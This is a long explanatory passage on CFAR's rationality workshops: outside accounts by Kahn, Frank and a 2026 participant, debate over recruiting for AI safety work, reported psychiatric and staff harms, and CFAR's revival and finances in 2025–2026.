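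Salamon meant the exercise to help people think, and told herself that she wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But she gave it a prominent place in CFAR's workshops for computer scientists and for MIRI's summer fellows largely because people who did it often came to take AI risk seriously. She later guessed that it had often let the more articulate side of a person overpower the less articulate one, even when the more articulate side was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily stopped worrying about burning out, went back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. She had several similar stories, and concluded that people had often used the technique to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe.

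This is nearly the opposite of what McCluskey hoped for. An exercise meant to correct biases might serve them instead, and the person doing it would feel the same relief either way. Salamon calls her account guesswork, and a few remembered cases are no better as data than a few testimonials. But she was criticising her own invention, so her doubts deserve more weight than a satisfied customer's praise.

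Salamon traced the problem to how CFAR chose what to teach. It kept classes that the staff found convincing and that students liked and seemed changed by. It gave much less weight to whether the classes helped anyone make progress on a hard problem in the outside world, partly because that takes a long time to find out. Salamon still thought the old workshops had done many people real good. Her list of the classes that seemed most useful for thinking included Focusing, two-person double crux, and the habit of spending five minutes by the clock on a problem before declaring it impossible, but not internal double crux.

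According to CFAR, the revived workshops keep about two-thirds of the old classes. The instructors now all work part-time, which gives them a chance to notice whether the techniques help in their lives outside CFAR. That is a sensible change, though it can't replace a trial of the techniques.

Exercises of this general kind can be tested. In *Mindfulness Reduces Information Avoidance*, Ash, Sgroi and colleagues found that two weeks of guided meditation, at 15 minutes a day, reduced people's tendency to avoid information that might cause them worry or regret. That tendency is a fair description of Chivers's "yuck". According to the version published in 2023, the trial had 261 participants, and the control group also did a guided activity for 15 minutes a day, so the benefit didn't come just from setting time aside.

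The design of the meditation study would carry over to internal double crux, though its result doesn't, because the two techniques are different. Researchers could recruit people who avoid thinking about some danger, give half of them Salamon's 90-minute session and the other half 90 minutes with a sympathetic listener, and then ask everyone for forecasts that could later be checked. Chivers had a sympathetic listener too, so this comparison would help separate the technique's effect from the listener's.

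## How other visitors and participants described CFAR

Chivers wrote about one conversation, but other writers have attended whole workshops. The fullest account by an outsider is Jennifer Kahn's *The Happiness Code* (2016), in the *New York Times Magazine*. In the summer of 2015 she spent four days with 36 participants and a dozen staff and volunteers in a rented house in San Leandro, near San Francisco, where some people slept on mattresses on the floor. Kahn lived 15 minutes away and repeatedly asked to sleep at home, but Galef insisted that people got much more out of a workshop if they stayed. Classes lasted 80 minutes and ran back to back for nine hours a day, with more after dinner.

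Kahn saw far more techniques than Chivers did and liked some much better than others. In "goal factoring", you list everything you hope to gain from a goal, look for other ways to get each thing, and then imagine having them all. If you would still be dissatisfied, you probably have a motive you haven't admitted. Kahn thought this was a fussy form of ordinary introspection. Her favourite was "propagating urges", attaching a vivid picture to a distant goal so that working towards it feels rewarding now. Valentine Smith, who disliked getting hot during push-ups but very much wanted to live a long time, pictured the heat burning away the free radicals that damage his cells.

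Kahn, like Chivers, found a specific fear behind a reluctance. Smith had told the class about a man with a suspicious mole who wouldn't see a doctor, as if avoiding bad news could stop it being true. The next day Kahn listed her reasons for not seeing a financial planner. She disliked the paperwork and was embarrassed by her income, but the real reason was that she was afraid of being told to spend less. She discovered this by making a list, so internal double crux isn't the only way to find such a fear.

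Kahn found other parts of the workshop "creepy, even cultish". She disliked the lack of privacy and the hints that anyone who behaved differently was being irrational, and on the Saturday she skipped dinner to hide in her room. Richard Hua, a programmer at Microsoft, told her he felt obliged to think like the people around him. When a volunteer said her commitment to rationality had caused trouble with her family and friends, Smith suggested she make new friends among the rationalists.

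Kahn also worried that CFAR offered quick fixes for deeper problems. Her partner in one exercise wanted to go to his jujitsu class more often, and they agreed that he could motivate himself by remembering how relaxed he felt afterwards. But he also told her that the idea of going regularly made him anxious, because he would have to keep going for ever. Salamon later told Kahn that problems serious enough for therapy were fairly rare, and that 90 per cent of the time a forgotten expense form had no deeper cause.

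In the weeks afterwards, Kahn caught herself putting off work, moved from cafés to a library, and paid for exercise classes in advance. She felt a bit happier, but couldn't tell whether the techniques had helped or anyone would improve after thinking about their habits for four days. Her verdict was kinder than the word "cultish" suggests. The LessWrong post that shared her article, *“The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR*, called it "mostly quite positive".

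### An earlier visitor and a later participant

Sam Frank attended a CFAR workshop in July 2013, two years before Kahn, for his Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015). The day after interviewing Yudkowsky, he went to an inn in Berkeley for a long weekend. There he met Benja, a German student who, much like Chivers, was in two minds about AI. Part of Benja thought the danger was crazy talk, but the probabilities had persuaded him otherwise. He had come to CFAR to stop procrastinating.

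Frank noticed people's joy at finding others like themselves and their interest in testable ideas. He also found CFAR "insular, overhygienic, and witheringly focused on productivity". His main objection was political. Frank was a democratic socialist who had been arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march, while almost everyone else at the workshop found politics upsetting and steered the conversation back to philosophy and maths. He thought rationalism showed a failure of imagination, and more classes probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

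Recent critics have mostly written about the rationalist movement as a whole. Ian Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, called rationalism an admirable project in many ways, but warned that people who push it too hard end up in fantasy. He illustrated the essay with portraits of the Zizians, a fringe group that US authorities have linked to several killings. Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), a hostile primer, lists "self-improvement workshops with messianic conviction" among the movement's ingredients. Because both pieces judge the wider community, they are weak evidence about what happens in a CFAR class.

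The best recent account is *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, which a participant posted on LessWrong in February 2026. Despite its title, it describes the workshop held in January 2026 on a ranch near Austin, Texas. The author had about six hours of classes a day, in groups of six to ten with one instructor. The best classes began with about 20 minutes of practical examples, followed by 40 minutes of practice in pairs. There were two or three hours of group activities, such as doing something outside your comfort zone in a barn. For another two or three hours, people sat in threes under blankets and talked about the biggest problems in their lives, and some cried.

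The author already knew the theory of cruxes, but found it much more useful to look for one with a trusted person sitting opposite. In a class on question substitution, the author realised that they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining themselves in the same situation. The author found some of the more theoretical classes too difficult to follow.

The biggest practical gain came from "Questing", in which one person works on a problem while a partner watches and helps, and then they swap roles. Talking to instructors during this activity saved the author at least 20 hours of research. The author admitted that this was closer to professional advice than to rationality training, and was probably available elsewhere. Getting to Texas from Australia took a day of flights, so the whole trip might not have been worth it.

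| Writer | Contact with CFAR | Techniques | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Long weekend, 2013 | Goal factoring, propagating urges, habit training | Warm and curious, but insular |
| Kahn | Four days and nights, 2015 | Goal factoring, propagating urges, trigger-action planning and others | Useful, in an unsettling setting |
| Chivers | One guided exercise, by 2019 | Internal double crux | Sounds mystical but isn't |
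| *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* | Four days, 2026 | Finding cruxes, question substitution, Questing | Useful and fun, if perhaps not worth the flights |

None of the other three writers describes internal double crux, the one technique Chivers tried. Their accounts do help explain why his chapter contains so little of the unease in Kahn's article. Living with the group troubled her most, and Chivers doesn't seem to have done that, so we can't tell from his chapter whether he would have found a workshop cultish.

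Other accounts differ because people reacted differently to the same thing. Ben Pace, who later questioned CFAR's evidence, was 18 when he sat in Kahn's goal-factoring group. Kahn found the exercise unimpressive, but it showed Pace, who had been very worried about getting into Oxford, that he could get much of what he wanted in other ways. The participant in Texas enjoyed being constantly among like-minded people, which had driven Kahn to her room, though the Texas workshop also had longer breaks.

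### Teaching or recruiting

CFAR both taught reasoning and recruited people to work on AI safety. People disagree about whether the recruiting distorted the teaching and whether participants knew enough about it.

Salamon told Kahn that when CFAR tested its classes in 2012, it found that people wanted help with email, eating and relationships, and few were keen to make their thinking more accurate. "We had to disguise the epistemic rationality content", Salamon said, meaning the training in how to form true beliefs. CFAR presented it as advice on productivity or relationships. Galef told Kahn that CFAR tried to stay "value neutral" and didn't focus its classes on MIRI. But in the same summer CFAR ran a three-week fellowship for MIRI. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a description of it as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

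CFAR officially announced its focus on AI in December 2016. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, one reader was relieved that CFAR would be open about its goals, but feared that it would attract fewer people. The reader thought people had until then come for the rationality and stayed for the existential risk. Someone else replied that fewer recruits would be fine if they were more relevant to AI safety. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, from December 2019, the staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting for AI alignment research but wouldn't be happy doing only that.

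The joint workshops with MIRI for computer scientists were openly part of a hiring process. One of Salamon's colleagues, commenting on CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops, recalled that the website said so and that most or all participants had a technical interview before they came. But about a quarter of the programme was Circling, a practice in which group members talk about how they feel towards one another in the moment. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, that the person wasn't good enough. The colleague said this could feel callous, but thought the staff, who had discussed the problem at the time, had handled it well. The colleague didn't know of anyone they had exploited.

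Salamon was harder on herself in CFAR's fundraising post of December 2025. She wrote that she had been scared about AI "all the time" and had gone to workshops partly to make progress on it. She had paid most attention to participants who might do good AI safety work, donate money, or organise other alumni, and had been too tired to take much interest in what else people could do. CFAR also had a financial reason to focus on AI. Between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way.

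Salamon denies deceiving participants. She says she generally told them about her plans for AI recruiting when relevant. A commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually stay just as biased, but others trust them more. Salamon agreed that this might be true, and said she hadn't meant that disclosure made anyone neutral.

The commenter's point also applies to Chivers. He was writing a book about people who feared AI, so he knew what his guide believed, and nobody needed to hide anything from him. But if Salamon was his guide, the person helping him examine his doubts was, by her own account, in a permanent state of emergency about AI. She could have been completely honest with him and still have examined the side she agreed with less critically.

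Recruiting could also backfire. Another commenter said that a CFAR workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful, and that they had come to think this was a bad result. A workshop that makes people better at pursuing their goals will help people building AI as well as those who want to make it safe.

Salamon says the revived CFAR isn't trying to recruit people to AI safety or persuade them to support particular policies. It no longer asks staff or guests to make sacrifices because the work might help with AI risk. If the new approach can't pay for itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. The participant's report from Texas fits this, since it doesn't mention being steered towards AI work.

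### Whether workshops harm some people

CFAR advises people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist before deciding. It also asks everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home. Adele Lopez, commenting on CFAR's announcement, thought these precautions missed the point. Lopez argued that people with psychosis lose the ability to tell what is real, and rationality is largely about getting better at that, so a successful workshop should help people who are prone to psychosis. If it sometimes harms them instead, Lopez thought, the organisers ought to stop and find out why.

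Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two who had a full-blown manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or soon after. The first, in CFAR's early years, had previously had a milder episode after reading the Sequences. The second, in about 2018, may also have had a mild episode before, and took cannabis from another participant during the comfort-zone exercise. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who had committed to a workshop but not yet attended, and that person cancelled because of it.

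These figures are too small to show much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in 500 has such an episode in any given year. In one month, 1,800 people would then have

1,800 × 1/500 × 1/12 = 0.3 episodes

Two is more than that, but both people were probably at higher risk than most. The comparison with people waiting to attend doesn't help either, because the difference between two cases and one is too small to support a conclusion. Salamon could also count only the episodes she had heard about, and someone who became ill a few weeks after going home might not have told CFAR.

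She added that people who run meditation retreats and other self-help courses occasionally see the same thing. Lopez accepted that CFAR might not be especially dangerous, but thought psychosis was far too common among rationalists in general. She argued that even if rationalists are prone to it, something still sets off each episode, and the community should investigate what. That seems right, and it applies to CFAR too. After the early case, CFAR's staff tried to get better at spotting warning signs, but this didn't prevent the later one.

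Sabien, who had left CFAR by then, said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going to the new workshops. Participants question their habits, emotions and goals away from home, among instructors with more status than they have. Sabien thought this made them vulnerable, and he didn't trust some of the staff to look after them. He claimed to have seen staff put their own aims ahead of participants' interests. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had no such problem, but even 5 per cent of 1,800 participants would be 90 people.

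Sabien did not name anyone or describe any incidents. One commenter complained that an accusation without details can keep an organisation under suspicion for years, because nobody can answer it. Sabien said that he was being as specific as he could, and that he would have liked to say more.

Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its basic duties to participants, but she suspected that a number of people had suffered subtle damage to their skills and outlook, in ways that neither they nor CFAR could easily track. She also said she had harmed people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Most of these people weren't at mainline workshops, and many desperately wanted to matter to AI safety. The practice she described closely resembles an internal double crux led by someone else, the kind of exercise Chivers did.

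Staff suffered too. In CFAR's fundraising post, Salamon recalls that many of them worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compares them to a touring band that is exhausted but must go on with the show. They also used CFAR's techniques to help colleagues push themselves harder, and some of this now seems unwholesome to her. She gives the staff's health as one reason for making all the instructors part-time.

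Other former staff remember CFAR more fondly. Lauren Lee, who had been a participant, a volunteer and an employee, said that it gave her confidence and common sense, and Adam Scholl recommended the new workshops. Their good experiences are consistent with Sabien's account, since he never claimed that most people came to harm. He has inside knowledge and little obvious reason to exaggerate, but without details nobody outside CFAR can tell how serious the problem was. Salamon and Sabien agree that this kind of work carries risks, and Salamon said that a workshop was riskier than a weekend of tennis.

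### CFAR since 2020

CFAR says it went "pretty quiet" between 2020 and mid-2025. The main exception was four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In 2025 CFAR tried a mini-workshop at Arbor Summer Camp, with about half old material and half new. It then held a pilot workshop in California from 5 to 9 November 2025 and the one near Austin in January 2026.

The new classes cover topics such as pride in craftsmanship, where people find the energy for hard work, and how to learn about yourself by logging the times your behaviour surprises you. Salamon wanted guests to feel like fellow hobbyists instead of pupils, and she thought the November workshop had achieved this. Questing came top in the participants' survey. In earlier years, she said, similar activities had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. One instructor told her he had liked the participants for the first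 time, instead of feeling at war with them.

CFAR was short of money when Salamon wrote her fundraising post in December 2025. It had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months, and hoped to raise another $200,000 to get comfortably through 2026. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. A workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit, but one with fewer people or more financial aid might not. If donations fell short, CFAR could sell its venue in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast, and fund itself from the proceeds for a few years.

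Salamon expected to run about four mainline workshops in 2026. CFAR seems to have run two, since its June notice of a workshop from 30 September to 4 October mentioned only the California and Austin workshops before it. On 3 December 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene invited applications in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* for the next workshop, in the San Francisco Bay Area from 23 to 27 March 2027, and promised "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".
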